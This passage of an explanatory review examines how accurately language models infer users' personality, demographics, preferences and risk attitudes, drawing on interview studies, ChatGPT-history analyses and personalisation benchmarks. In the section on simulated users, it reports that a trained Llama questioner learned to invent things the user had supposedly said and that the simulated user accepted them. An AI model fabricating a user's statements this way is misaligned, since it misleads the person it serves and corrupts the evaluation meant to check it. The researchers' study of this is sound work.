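When a text says little about a person, the best guess is close to the average. Suppose a model's impressions correlate with people's conscientiousness scores at 0.25, and its impression of one speaker is one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) above the average. The guess that minimizes squared error is then only a quarter of a standard deviation above the average. In the interview study, the average was 2.74 and the standard deviation 1.30, so the guess should be about 3.07. Guessing 4.04, a full standard deviation above the average, would overstate how much the text reveals.

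A well-calibrated model that knows little about its users is right to guess close to the average, but it will then describe almost everyone as roughly typical. It will rarely identify the unusually anxious or careless people for whom a different answer would matter most. This problem doesn't show up in correlations, which stay the same if every guess moves closer to the average by the same proportion.

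Zhu and colleagues found a different fault in the prompted models, which gave too many moderate and high scores and too few low ones. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, the models placed nearly 300 more of the 518 people in the high range than had rated themselves that high. The guesses were therefore not pulled toward this group's average, but they may have been pulled toward what the models treat as typical. Zhu and colleagues compare this to the agreeable, articulate character that chatbot training tends to produce.

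The size of the errors confirms this, because GPT-4.1 mini did worse than if it had guessed the group's average for everyone. That guess would have given a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) equal to the standard deviation, which was 1.30 for conscientiousness and 1.13 for agreeableness. GPT-4.1 mini's errors were 1.62 and 1.71, and they exceeded the standard deviation for the other three traits too. Its scores did contain a little information about who was more conscientious than whom.

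The direction of the bias can change with the model and the task. In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, GPT-4 tended to score people too low on every trait. Developers could correct a constant bias if they had questionnaire scores from a sample of their own users. Without those scores, an agent that uses a threshold, for example to recommend savings accounts to anyone below a certain risk tolerance, could misclassify many people even if it ranked them well.

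### How much a noisy questionnaire explains

Poor measurement lowers correlations, and a ten-item questionnaire has only two statements for each trait. In the stress interviews, Zhu and colleagues estimated its reliability at 0.43 for openness and 0.69 for conscientiousness. Even perfect estimates of openness would therefore correlate with the questionnaire at only about 0.65, the square root of 0.43. For conscientiousness, the maximum would be about 0.83.

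Noise in the questionnaire is not enough to explain the failures. If a model's guesses correlated with people's true openness at 0.50, the noise would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.33, but the prompted models' correlations were close to zero. Correcting for the noise raises GPT-4.1 mini's best result, for conscientiousness, only from 0.25 to 0.30. Peters and colleagues used a questionnaire with six times as many items, and the average correlation from the helpful assistant's conversations was still only 0.12.

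The same correction makes the best fine-tuned result look even more surprising. Dividing 0.72 by 0.83 gives about 0.87, which would mean that the model could infer people's conscientiousness very accurately from some 15 minutes of talk about other subjects. Differences between the five groups would more easily produce such a high figure.

### Why personal facts are easier

Models infer some personal facts much more accurately than personality. In Zaman and Garimella's study, Llama 3.3 usually inferred users' country correctly from their ChatGPT histories. That study builds on earlier work in which language models accurately inferred personal attributes from public Reddit profiles.

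People seldom tell a chatbot their age or gender, but they mention many things related to these traits. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Of those messages, a quarter concerned jobs or education and almost a fifth concerned lifestyle and habits, while only 1.5% gave an age and 0.3% a gender. A single question about a national exam or a local tax can be enough to identify the user's country, and later messages will rarely contradict it. But no single message can establish whether someone is conscientious, because conscientious people also miss deadlines.

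Facts such as which country someone lives in are also easier to check than personality scores, because people rarely get them wrong. A score of 2.5 for agreeableness depends on the questionnaire, how people interpret its statements and whom they compare themselves with. A model could infer a person's traits accurately and still fail to predict how harshly they would rate themselves.

But some facts are hard to infer from what people write. Zaman and Garimella had the ChatGPT histories of 212 Indian participants, along with their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing. ChatGPT histories gave the best results for age bracket (F1 of 0.54), education (0.78) and voting preference (0.52). YouTube searches were better for religion (0.83), and Google searches were better for income (0.62). Income and voting preference remained hard to infer from any source, although people can report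 both. Gender scored 0.86 to 0.90 from every source, but 174 of the 212 participants were men, and a program that always answered "man" would have scored about 0.74.

Age is harder to infer than country or gender. Across all 1,057 users, Llama's F1 for age bracket was 0.51, only slightly above the 0.48 of a classifier using simple features. For country, Llama scored 0.86 and the classifier 0.52. When Llama settled on the correct age bracket, it typically needed 70% of the user's history to do so, compared with 5% for country. What people write about changes only gradually with age, and a 50-year-old who asks about 3D modelling software can look much like a 25-year-old who does.

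This matters for chatbots that estimate users' ages to protect minors. Zaman and Garimella's youngest participants were 18, so their results don't give an error rate for identifying users under 18. Even a fairly accurate system would misclassify many adults, because they outnumber minors. Suppose 10% of users are minors, and the system flags 90% of them but also 5% of adults. Among 1,000 users, it would flag 90 minors and 45 adults, so one in three flagged users would be an adult, and it would miss ten minors.

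## Preferences inferred from the questions people ask

People usually ask a question because the answer would help them decide or do something, so a listener can often work out what they want from what they ask. In an experiment that the psychologist Herbert Clark published in 1979, researchers telephoned liquor merchants and asked whether a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than $5. When the caller began by saying that he wanted to buy some bourbon, merchants often gave the exact price. When he began by saying that he had $5 to spend, more of them answered only yes or no. Each opening suggested a different reason for asking the same question.

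### Reasoning back from a question to a goal

Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2015), in *Why do you ask?*, express this reasoning with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | question) ∝ P(question | goal) × P(goal)

When someone asks a question, they are more likely to have a particular goal if people with that goal often ask that question and if the goal is common to begin with. An ideal predictor would infer a writer's type in the same way, from how often writers of that type produce such text and how common the type is.

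Suppose that 10% of the people who ask a chatbot for recipes avoid sugar, 5% are cooking for someone else who does, and 85% do neither. People in the first two groups ask for a low-sugar recipe with probability 0.4, and the rest with probability 0.01, perhaps out of curiosity. Multiplying each group's share by its probability gives 0.04, 0.02 and 0.0085, which sum to 0.0685. After one request for a low-sugar recipe, the probability that the user avoids sugar is 0.04 / 0.0685, or 58%, and the probability that they are cooking for someone else who does is 29%. The request raises both probabilities almost sixfold but leaves their ratio at two to one, because both groups are equally likely to ask for such recipes.

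How likely someone is to ask a question also depends on what else they could have asked. Hawkins and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which four animals (a dalmatian, a poodle, a cat and a whale) were hidden behind gates. The person looking for one of them could ask only about a "dalmatian", "dog", "pet" or "animal", and the person answering then revealed what was behind one gate. Both dogs are correct answers to a question about a "dog", but participants (125 recruited, 11 excluded) strongly preferred to reveal the poodle. Someone looking for the dalmatian would have asked for it by name. A model that inferred the asker's goal correlated at 0.95 with participants' answers, compared with 0.80 for a model that addressed only the literal question.

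The players had an unusual advantage because they knew all the possible goals and questions. Hawkins and Goodman's later paper of the same name, *Why do you ask?* (2017), starts from the premise that askers have private goals that answerers do not know. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* points out that people can have broader goals than their question suggests, including goals other than getting information.

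People nevertheless reason about such goals in less artificial settings. In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023), participants answered questions in 30 short scenarios. In one, a customer asks for iced tea at a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. About half of the answers offered only the closest substitute, such as the iced coffee, and only 10% listed everything. In a second experiment, the researchers changed the situation but not the alternatives, and participants changed what they offered. GPT-3 listed every alternative in 42% of its answers in that experiment, compared with 3% for people. Showing GPT-3 an example with the reasoning written out reduced this to 9%.

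Newer models can supply much of this reasoning. *Relevant answers to polar questions* (Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2025) developed a version of the theory in which the answerer infers what decision the asker faces. In *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025), GPT-4o-mini proposed possible goals and rated how useful each alternative would be for those goals, and a program combined the results using Bayes' rule. The combination predicted people's answers about as well as a version the researchers had specified by hand, and better than a single prompt that asked GPT-4o-mini to follow an example of the same reasoning.

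These experiments measure whether a model's answer resembles the one a person would give. The customer in the café is fictional, so she has no real preference to check the answer against. Her goal also lasts for only one order, whereas a personal assistant would need to infer preferences that still hold the next time.

### Discovering preferences by asking

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can discover preferences that users do not mention at the start. Each conversation has a simulated user with hidden preferences, an assistant and a judge. After every exchange, the assistant writes a complete answer to the user's request, and the judge checks it against the hidden preferences. The conversation ends in success as soon as an answer satisfies all of them, or in failure if the turns run out first. GPT-4o played both the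 user and the judge. The assistants were four smaller models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

The benchmark has three tasks. The first is a game of 20 Questions, in which the assistant has to identify an object. In the question-answering task, a user with one to three preferences asks for advice, and the assistant can ask up to ten questions. The summarisation task works the same way, except that the preferences concern how to summarise a text.

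In 20 Questions, being told the category made a large difference. GPT-4o-mini identified 93% of fruits when told that the object was a fruit and 20% when not told. In the question-answering task, success depended heavily on the subject. The table gives the percentage of successful conversations, averaged over the four assistants.

| Subject | One preference | Two preferences | Three preferences |
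|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 98 | 97 | 91 |
| Personal finance | 83 | 76 | 81 |
| Pet ownership | 86 | 76 | 69 |
| Restaurants when travelling | 83 | 43 | 39 |
| Shopping | 63 | 43 | 32 |

More preferences usually made the task harder, except in personal finance, where success was higher with three preferences than with two. Each subject had only ten users, so small differences mean little. Summarisation was also harder in most cases with three preferences than with two. With three, success at summarisation ranged from 44% for Mistral on patents to 93% for Qwen on physics papers.

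The assistants discovered these preferences mainly by asking about them. For example, one user wanted restaurant recommendations for Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then the type of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, and the user replied that they avoid spicy food entirely. Because the user stated this preference, the assistant inferred only which question to ask. Qwen discussed regional dishes in detail and asked about dietary restrictions two turns later than GPT-4o-mini.

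The scores may also be too high. Three newer models reviewed the judge's work and rated it as having followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations. The assistant gets up to ten attempts, so if the judge wrongly approved 5% of unsatisfactory answers, and its errors were independent, an assistant that learned nothing would still succeed in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of conversations. An answer can also satisfy a preference by accident. With one medical preference, GPT-4o-mini succeeded after fewer than two questions on average, perhaps because a careful answer to a medical question suits most people.

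The assistant sometimes failed even after picking up on a preference. Tsaknakis and colleagues found that its most frequent errors were contradicting a preference the user had already revealed and applying it only in part.

### Knowing a preference and acting on it

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, test both whether a model knows a preference and whether it acts on that same preference. They wrote each of 1,000 preferences from 50 artificial users into a conversation in three ways. In the explicit version of one example, a user with a pollen allergy says she gets hay fever every spring. In the incidental version, she asks for help polishing an email that mentions frequent sneezing and a plan to meet in a tea house instead of the park. In the inferential version, she says that she sneezes and her eyes water when it is windy and the trees are in blossom, and that she wants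 tablets that don't cause drowsiness, but she never mentions an allergy.

After many such conversations, the model gets a direct question in the "know" test, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In the "act" test, it gets a request that the allergy should affect, such as one for a location and packing list for a spring picnic. A model passes if a judge finds that its answer reflects the preference more than the answer it gives without the conversations. The table gives the pass rates, in percent, of two models that had the full history in their prompts.

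| How the preference appears | GPT-4o, know | GPT-4o, act | Gemini 3.1 Flash, know | Gemini 3.1 Flash, act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 99.0 | 37.7 | 99.5 | 71.9 |
| Incidental | 37.2 | 22.7 | 56.1 | 37.6 |
| Inferential | 60.7 | 27.4 | 80.9 | 50.8 |

Both models could report nearly every stated preference, but GPT-4o acted on little more than a third of them. Claude 4.6 Sonnet did best at acting on preferences it had inferred. It passed the know test for 80.4% of the inferential preferences and acted on 62.3% of those. Among the preferences that the tested systems had identified, those related to health and therapy were the least likely to affect the answers.

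Incidental preferences were harder for models to report than inferential ones, although the inferential version was meant to require more reasoning. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the subject of the conversation, since the inferential conversations are about things related to the preference, whereas an email about meeting a friend contains it only as a side detail. The inferential clues are also strong, as sneezing, blossoms and a request for tablets suggest hay fever to almost anyone. A model might therefore do well on this test and still miss fainter clues in ordinary requests.

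The know test also helps the model by mentioning what to look for, such as seasonal allergies, whereas an assistant planning a picnic has to think of allergies unprompted. Models without the conversations answered fewer than 3% of the know questions correctly, but they may have declined to guess, so this figure does not show how well guessing would work. In the act test, GPT-4o-mini acted on 14.4% of incidental preferences, but it could report only 9.1%. Some of its passes may have been accidents, or it may have used clues that it could not put into words.

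Feng and colleagues examined 722 cases in which Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts from conversations, failed to act on a user's preference while running on GPT-4o-mini. In 31% of the cases, the model passed when given the relevant conversation, so the problem was retrieval. In another 53%, it passed only when given the preference in plain words, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". In the remaining 16%, even that did not help. Among failures involving inferential preferences, the model needed the preference spelled out in 61%. An assistant that states its inferences before answering might avoid many of these failures, but it would also carry any wrong inference into later answers.

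### Clues that recur across conversations

One request may reflect a passing need, so an assistant has to combine evidence from different occasions to infer lasting preferences. *CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao et al., 2026) tests this with 20 artificial users whose conversations include images and voice messages. In the implicit version, the clues appear only in the background. For instance, a user never mentions a cat, but cat supplies appear at the edge of several photographs and a cat can be heard in voice messages. The test uses multiple-choice questions, some of which call for recommendations based on the user's habits.

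People who read a text version of the histories answered 83% of questions correctly, whether the clues were explicit or implicit. Alibaba's Qwen3.6, given its own text version of the full history, answered 77% correctly with explicit clues and 38% with implicit ones. The study also reports the two reference points that Garg recommends. Without any history, Qwen answered 30% of the explicit questions and 26% of the implicit ones correctly, and with a clear written description of the relevant clues, it answered 85% and 81%. The full history thus gave Qwen 85% of the possible improvement for explicit clues but only 23% for implicit ones. Since Qwen could answer most of the implicit questions when the clues were clearly described, most of those clues were lost either in the captions or in its reading of the long history. The clues are mostly objects and sounds, so the result may not apply to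 clues in a user's wording.

A history can also make a model too confident. Some of Hu and colleagues' questions have no supporting evidence, so the correct response is that the history is insufficient. On the explicit version of these questions, GPT-5.4-mini gave that response 52% of the time without a history and 17% with the full history.

*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) comes closer to testing general preferences. An agent that books travel or controls appliances has to fill in details the user leaves out. If a user has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car, and then asks for a flight without naming a class, the agent should infer a preference for low cost and choose economy. The benchmark covers five preferences: low cost, high cost, a favourite celebrity, energy saving and doing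 things alone.

The researchers distinguish three levels of difficulty. In recall, the missing detail appears repeatedly in the user's history, so the agent can copy it. In induction, it appears once, and the agent needs the user's other choices to tell whether it reflects a preference. In transfer, it never appears, as in the flight example. The table gives average F1 scores, out of 100, for five models when the new request contained no other clues.

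| Method | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 49 | 39 | 18 |
| A-MEM, a memory system that links notes | 64 | 56 | 13 |
| PREFINE, the researchers' method | 78 | 72 | 32 |

A-MEM made it easier to find earlier choices but did not help when the agent had to generalise from them. PREFINE writes down a hypothesis about the user's preferences after each session, checks it against all earlier choices and revises it if necessary. In a comparison using three of the models, PREFINE scored 58 with this checking and only 22 when it accepted its initial hypotheses. Even with PREFINE, transfer remained much harder than the other two levels. The agent also had an advantage over an ordinary chatbot because it could see the user's actual choices, and these revealed preferences are better evidence of what someone wants than questions are.

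### Inferring compared with asking

An assistant can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a few questions help when the assistant knows nothing about the user. The preferences it covers concern how to explain the answer to a problem, for example with humour, formal definitions or worked examples. Each problem has 15 possible preferences, but a typical user cares about only two to four of them.

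The CAPE method first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. It then asks a new user five questions, choosing each one by how much the answer should reveal about the whole profile. If a user rejects a conversational tone, for example, CAPE assigns a higher probability to the user liking formal definitions and asks about that next. It can also predict preferences it has not asked about. The score runs from 0 for a generic answer to 100 for an answer based on the user's true profile.

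Across four kinds of problem, CAPE averaged 80.8. A Llama model that Bose and colleagues had trained by trial and error to ask good questions averaged 68.5, and the same model with only a prompt averaged about 25. Assuming that every user had the average preferences, without asking anything, scored 75.5, higher than both Llama models. CAPE's five questions therefore closed about a fifth of the gap between this average profile and a perfect one. Any method of personalisation has to beat the average profile, just as any method of inferring personal traits has to beat the majority baseline.

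The benefit of asking also depends on what the assistant would do with the answer. Suppose the chatbot in the recipe example can save a note that the user avoids sugar. A correct note is worth 1 point, a wrong one is worth −1, and saving nothing is worth 0. If the probability that the user avoids sugar is 58%, saving the note immediately is worth an average of 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16 points. If the chatbot asks first and gets a truthful answer, it saves only correct notes, which is worth an average of 0.58 points. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the interruption loses less than 0.42 points. At a probability of 95%, the limit would be 0.05.

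*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called REVOIR that makes this calculation. A language model lists what the user might want and estimates how likely each possibility is. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and the actions the assistant would take after each answer. REVOIR asks a question only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking.

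One test of REVOIR uses household tasks, such as making breakfast, for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When its prompt included examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model that other researchers had trained for this test satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions. Knowing what other people want therefore helped here too.

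When a user can easily correct a mistake, it can be more efficient for the assistant to act on its best guess and learn from the correction than to ask first. In a test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer clarifications in total when users could correct its answers. Giving ordinary models more time to reason did not enable them to judge when to ask and when to guess. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few clarifying questions at its higher reasoning settings.

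Neither study compares asking users about their preferences with inferring the same preferences from earlier conversations, and scores from different benchmarks cannot substitute for that comparison. The closest comparison is from personality research, where Peters and colleagues found much higher correlations when a chatbot's task was to assess users than when it was simply to help them. An assistant can also combine the two approaches by using an inference from earlier requests to choose which question to ask, then using a truthful answer to correct the inference before acting on it.

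### What simulated users leave out

Nearly all of these results come from artificial users whose hidden preferences the researchers assigned. This makes the inferences easy to score, but it also removes much of the difficulty of making them. In most of the benchmarks, users give a clue because they have the preference, and few give the same clue for another reason. In the recipe example, people who do not avoid sugar sometimes ask for low-sugar recipes too. If they never did, the probability that the user avoids sugar would be 100% after a single request, instead of 58%.

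The way the benchmarks were built makes the clues even clearer. Feng and colleagues used conversations that GPT-5 had written to convey particular preferences. Hu and colleagues discarded 43% of their initial samples in automatic checks and 22% of the rest after human review, partly to ensure that the evidence was valid. Yoon and colleagues assembled many of their users from separate dialogues, required choices that support a preference to outnumber those that conflict with it, and excluded preferences that human reviewers found ambiguous. Such checks are reasonable because a test needs correct answers, but they remove the cases in which a careful reader would be unsure.

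People often make requests that reveal little about their own preferences. A nurse may ask about low-sugar meals for patients, a father may ask about a horror film his daughter wants to see, and a novelist may ask about yachts. Work creates a particular problem, since a user who polishes emails for a manager will show the chatbot the manager's allergies and travel plans. Someone may also book cheap hotels for work because an employer sets the budget, then spend freely on holiday. An assistant that attributes all these details to the user will mix other people's details into the user's profile.

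Simulated users can also be too cooperative. Bose and colleagues tried a version of their test in which the user elaborated on each answer. The Llama model they had trained to ask questions learned to invent things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user accepted these claims, though a real person would probably have objected. To avoid this, the researchers used simulated users who answer briefly and volunteer nothing, but those users are still more consistent than real people, whose preferences can change or conflict.

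A better test would use logs from real users who separately reported their preferences. Zaman and Garimella's study of ChatGPT histories comes close, because its Indian participants reported how they vote. Llama 3.3 had trouble inferring this from their chats. One political preference in one sample is too little evidence to generalize about tastes, but it is a reason to doubt that high scores on artificial users will carry over to real ones.

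### From a taste to a trait

Even if a model correctly infers that someone avoids sugar, it has learned little about their general character. They may be health-conscious, diabetic, training for a race or just not fond of sweet food. The recipe request is evidence for each explanation only because it suggests that they avoid sugar, so the model usually cannot learn more about a general trait from the request than it would from knowing that fact.

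Suppose that 30% of users are health-conscious, and that half of them avoid sugar, compared with 20% of everyone else. If a user is certain to avoid sugar, the probability that they are health-conscious rises to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.14), or 52%. More requests for low-sugar recipes could strengthen the evidence that the user avoids sugar, but they would not raise the probability above 52% if health-conscious people and others who avoid sugar make such requests equally often. To infer more about whether the user is health-conscious, a model would need other evidence, such as questions about sleep, exercise or vaccinations.

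Of these benchmarks, the transfer task of Yoon and colleagues comes closest to this problem, because the agent has to apply a pattern from several kinds of choice to a new one. Models did worst on it, even though the researchers kept each user's dominant preference consistent across activities. A real person may save money on flights and spend it on restaurants, so a model that correctly inferred both habits would still be wrong to call the person thrifty. Likewise, someone who asks several questions about the worst that could happen to a used car may be worried only about that car.

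## How risk attitudes are measured and how they appear in writing

Someone who worries about what could go wrong with a used car may be relaxed about a pension. Psychologists and economists have studied this kind of consistency for decades, but they still disagree about how to measure a risk attitude and whether each person has only one. This affects any test of a language model's guess about a user's risk attitude, because researchers have to check the guess against some measure, and different measures often give different results.

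### Questions, lotteries and records of behaviour

Clatterbuck and colleagues would match each user with a suitable agent using the general risk question, which asks people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The agent would plan to arrive six hours early for an international flight if the user answered 0 or 1, and one hour early if the user answered 9 or 10.

Other questionnaires ask about risk-taking in particular parts of life. The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT, asks people how likely they are to do things such as ride in a taxi without seat belts. Its questions cover investment, gambling, health, recreation, ethics and social life.

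Many economists distrust such answers because respondents lose nothing by answering inaccurately. They prefer to observe choices between lotteries, often for real money. In Holt and Laury's list of ten choices, option A pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher amount is the same for both options, starting at 10% and rising by 10 percentage points per row. The fifth row is the first where option B has the higher average payout, at $1.98 against $1.80. A risk-neutral person switches from A to B there, and a risk-averse person switches later.

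The switching point does not show why someone is cautious. A person whose utility is the square root of the payout prefers A in the sixth row (expected utility of 1.35 for A and 1.30 for B) and switches to B in the seventh (1.37 for A and 1.47 for B). Buchak's Bob, who squares the probability of doing better, switches in the same row. He values A at $1.74 and B at $1.45 in the sixth row, and A at $1.80 and B at $1.94 in the seventh.

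Psychologists also use games to measure risk attitudes. In the balloon task, participants earn money by inflating a simulated balloon but lose the money if the balloon pops before they stop.

Researchers can also ask people about their behaviour, such as how many cigarettes they smoke or how often they gamble. But behaviour depends on more than risk attitude. A person without a car cannot speed, and a smoker may be addicted. An investment agent with access to a user's past trades would have better evidence, because trades are the same kind of decision the agent has to make.

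### How well the measures agree

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) had 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin complete 39 measures of risk preference in a day-long session. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined surveys that followed people over time, covering 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. The table gives the average correlations between pairs of measures. "Self-ratings" are people's answers about their willingness to take risks or similar tendencies, and "tasks" are lotteries and games.

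| Pair of measures | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Two self-ratings | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Two reports of behaviour | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Two tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Self-rating and reported behaviour | 0.13 | about 0.1 or less |
| Self-rating and task | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |
| Reported behaviour and task | 0.03 | about 0.1 or less |

Self-ratings agree with one another more than other kinds of measures do, though only moderately. The lower figure from Frey and colleagues may partly reflect their choice of questionnaires, some of which measured impulsivity or thrill-seeking. Frey and colleagues also removed the effects of age and sex, which would otherwise make the measures look more alike. Neither study provides much evidence that lottery choices and self-ratings measure the same thing.

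Bagaïni and colleagues also estimated the measures' reliability, which averaged 0.61 for self-ratings, 0.60 for reported behaviour and 0.25 for tasks. Reliability for reported behaviour ranged from 0.18 for ethical risks to 0.91 for smoking. On longer timescales, self-ratings were somewhat less stable than the Big Five personality traits, and they were most stable in middle age.

Noise in the tasks explains part of the disagreement. If a self-rating and a task measured the same trait, reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 would limit their correlation to √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39. The observed correlation is at most about 0.1, which would correspond to a true correlation of at most about 0.26 after correcting for noise. Reliability also accounted for less than 1% of the differences in how strongly pairs of measures correlated. Even a model that perfectly inferred people's answers to the general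 question could therefore predict very little about their choices between lotteries.

Small changes in method also alter the results. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an experiment by Holt and Laury in which participants chose more cautiously for real money than in hypothetical choices, especially when the stakes were high. A constant shift toward caution would be easy to correct, but different methods also rank the same people differently. *How people know their risk preference* (Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues, 2020) cites more recent work that found hypothetical lotteries to be workable substitutes for paid ones. Hypothetical lotteries would be cheaper to run, but using them would not make lottery results agree with self-ratings.

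### Predicting what people do

Self-ratings are the more reliable measure, and there is some evidence that they also predict behaviour. Clatterbuck and colleagues base their proposal largely on a survey of 22,000 Germans by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues, in which risk attitudes were related to smoking, traffic offences, occupation, sport and migration. Bagaïni and colleagues are more guarded. They acknowledge support for some self-ratings but say that too few studies have tested prediction, especially of objective outcomes such as hospital visits or investment portfolios.

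A Swedish survey raises further doubts. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, asked 760 people 19 questions about their behaviour, from smoking and gambling to missing deadlines and passing on secrets. They then compared statistical models with every possible combination of 16 predictors, giving more weight to models the data supported best. A predictor counted as important if the models that included it received most of the weight.

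Impulsivity was the strongest predictor of how often people took risks, with a standardised coefficient of 0.34, followed by thrill-seeking (0.20), willingness to take health risks (0.19), willingness to take social risks (0.11) and being a man (0.09). General risk preference, measured with a multi-item scale, predicted how often people took risks on its own but did not improve predictions once the models included the other variables.

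The general question can still be useful to an assistant that knows nothing else about its user, but this result suggests that the answer partly reflects impulsivity and thrill-seeking, or attitudes in particular areas of life. The outcome measure also favours impulsivity somewhat, because it includes procrastination and starting arguments. Participants reported their own behaviour and were recruited through friends, Facebook groups and posters, and two-thirds were women. In *Hedonic Risk Preference Associated with High-Risk Behaviors under COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of Japanese medical students, general risk preference was associated with risky behaviour during the pandemic even after controlling for knowledge and overconfidence, but attitude to monetary risk was not.

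An agent predicting a user's behaviour should take impulsivity into account. But a user who regrets impulsive purchases probably doesn't want an assistant that makes more of them, however accurately it measures impulsivity. In that case the general question might be a better guide to what the user wants, even if it predicts behaviour less well.

### One general trait or many specific ones

If people have one general risk attitude, an assistant could learn it from questions about holidays and apply it to investments. If they have many separate attitudes, it would have to learn each one from the relevant decisions.

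Evidence for a general attitude comes mainly from self-ratings. Dohmen and colleagues asked people about their willingness to take risks in general and in their careers, leisure, driving, health and finances. The ratings correlated at about 0.5, and a single component accounted for about 60% of the variation. The 60% is largely the same result in another form. If six ratings all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first component's share is:

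(1 + 5 × 0.5) / 6 = 58%

A correlation of 0.5 is substantial for a psychological trait, but an assistant that used a person's risk rating in one area to predict their rating in another would place only about 67 people in 100 on the correct side of the average.

Frey and colleagues found a general factor across their 39 measures, similar to the general factor of intelligence, and called it R. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, which uses the same data, reports that R accounts for 61% of the explained variance. Seven specific factors, such as health, finance and traffic, account for the rest. These percentages leave out the variation that the factors do not explain, so R accounts for less than 61% of all the differences between people. In 109 participants who repeated the measures after six months, R had a retest reliability of 0.85, which is good evidence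 that it measures something lasting.

The dispute is mainly about what R measures. R emerged from self-ratings, while lottery choices formed a specific factor of their own. The lotteries may be poor measures of a real general trait, or R may partly reflect a consistent way of describing oneself in questionnaires. R's connection with activities such as smoking is evidence against the second explanation, but people also reported those activities themselves, so the two measures could share some of the same bias.

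Measures of risk attitude agree better when they concern the same part of life, which is the strongest evidence that these attitudes are specific to a domain. Bagaïni and colleagues found that whether two measures shared a domain explained more of the variation in correlations than any other property of the measures they examined. Asp and colleagues likewise found that willingness to take health and social risks best predicted behaviour in those two areas. Frey and colleagues accept that risk attitudes have both general and specific components, and Clatterbuck and colleagues do the same in practice. Their agent would start from the general question but would not apply what it learned about a user's investments to decisions about health.

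Apparent differences in attitude can also arise because people see the same activity differently. Rolison (2023), in *The Psychological Drivers of Self-Reported Risk Preference*, uses a model that separates a person's perception of risk from how much that risk puts them off:

willingness = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c

Suppose a climber and a beginner both have a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0, and both rate the benefit of climbing at 5. The climber rates its risk at 2, which gives a willingness of 3, while the beginner rates it at 5, which gives a willingness of 0. They have the same attitude to risk, because b is the same for both, but the climber thinks climbing is safer. Similarly, a user who asks about worst cases may dislike risk or may just think this particular plan is dangerous.

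### What people write to explain their rating

Arslan and colleagues tested whether readers can work out a person's risk attitude from a short text. They used two German surveys in which 3,493 people answered the general risk question. Respondents then wrote or said which experiences or behaviour they had been thinking of, and listed up to three of the biggest risks they had taken in the past year. Across both questions, the median answer was ten words long.

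Nine readers, aged 23 to 36, each read about 1,000 answers, with three readers per answer. They estimated each writer's self-rating from the text alone. The average of their estimates correlated with the self-ratings at 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.31).

That is a clear result for ten words, and close to the correlation of 0.31 that another study found when one household member judged another's lottery choices. But a correlation of this size is too weak to identify an individual's attitude. In the larger survey, guessing the average rating for everyone would give a typical error of 2.4 points, and estimates with a correlation of 0.27 would reduce it only to about 2.3. Correcting for noise in the ratings, using the reliability of 0.61 from Bagaïni and colleagues, raises the correlation to about 0.35.

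The readers agreed with one another more than they agreed with the writers. Agreement among the readers was 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical estimates, and 0.63 when the researchers gave more weight to confident judgments. Language models showed the same pattern when they judged personality from interviews. Agreement among readers, whether people or models, is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

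Most of the clues the readers used were valid. People who listed more risks, or who thought the risks had been worth taking, tended to rate themselves as more willing to take risks. People who mentioned avoiding risks, or who named investments as a risky activity, tended to give lower ratings. The readers also used activities such as motorcycling as clues. They took vague answers as a sign of caution, but vague writers were no more cautious than others. A language model could easily make the same mistake with a user who gives few details.

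Confident readers were more accurate, and unsure readers kept their estimates closer to the middle of the scale, as they should when a text reveals little. Accuracy also depended on what the researchers had asked. In the Berlin survey, where respondents wrote their answers on paper and also said whether their risks had been worthwhile, the correlation was 0.33. It was 0.21 in the national survey, where interviewers typed shorter spoken answers, and between 0.10 and 0.18 for people who had answered only the question about what they were thinking of, though they also wrote very little.

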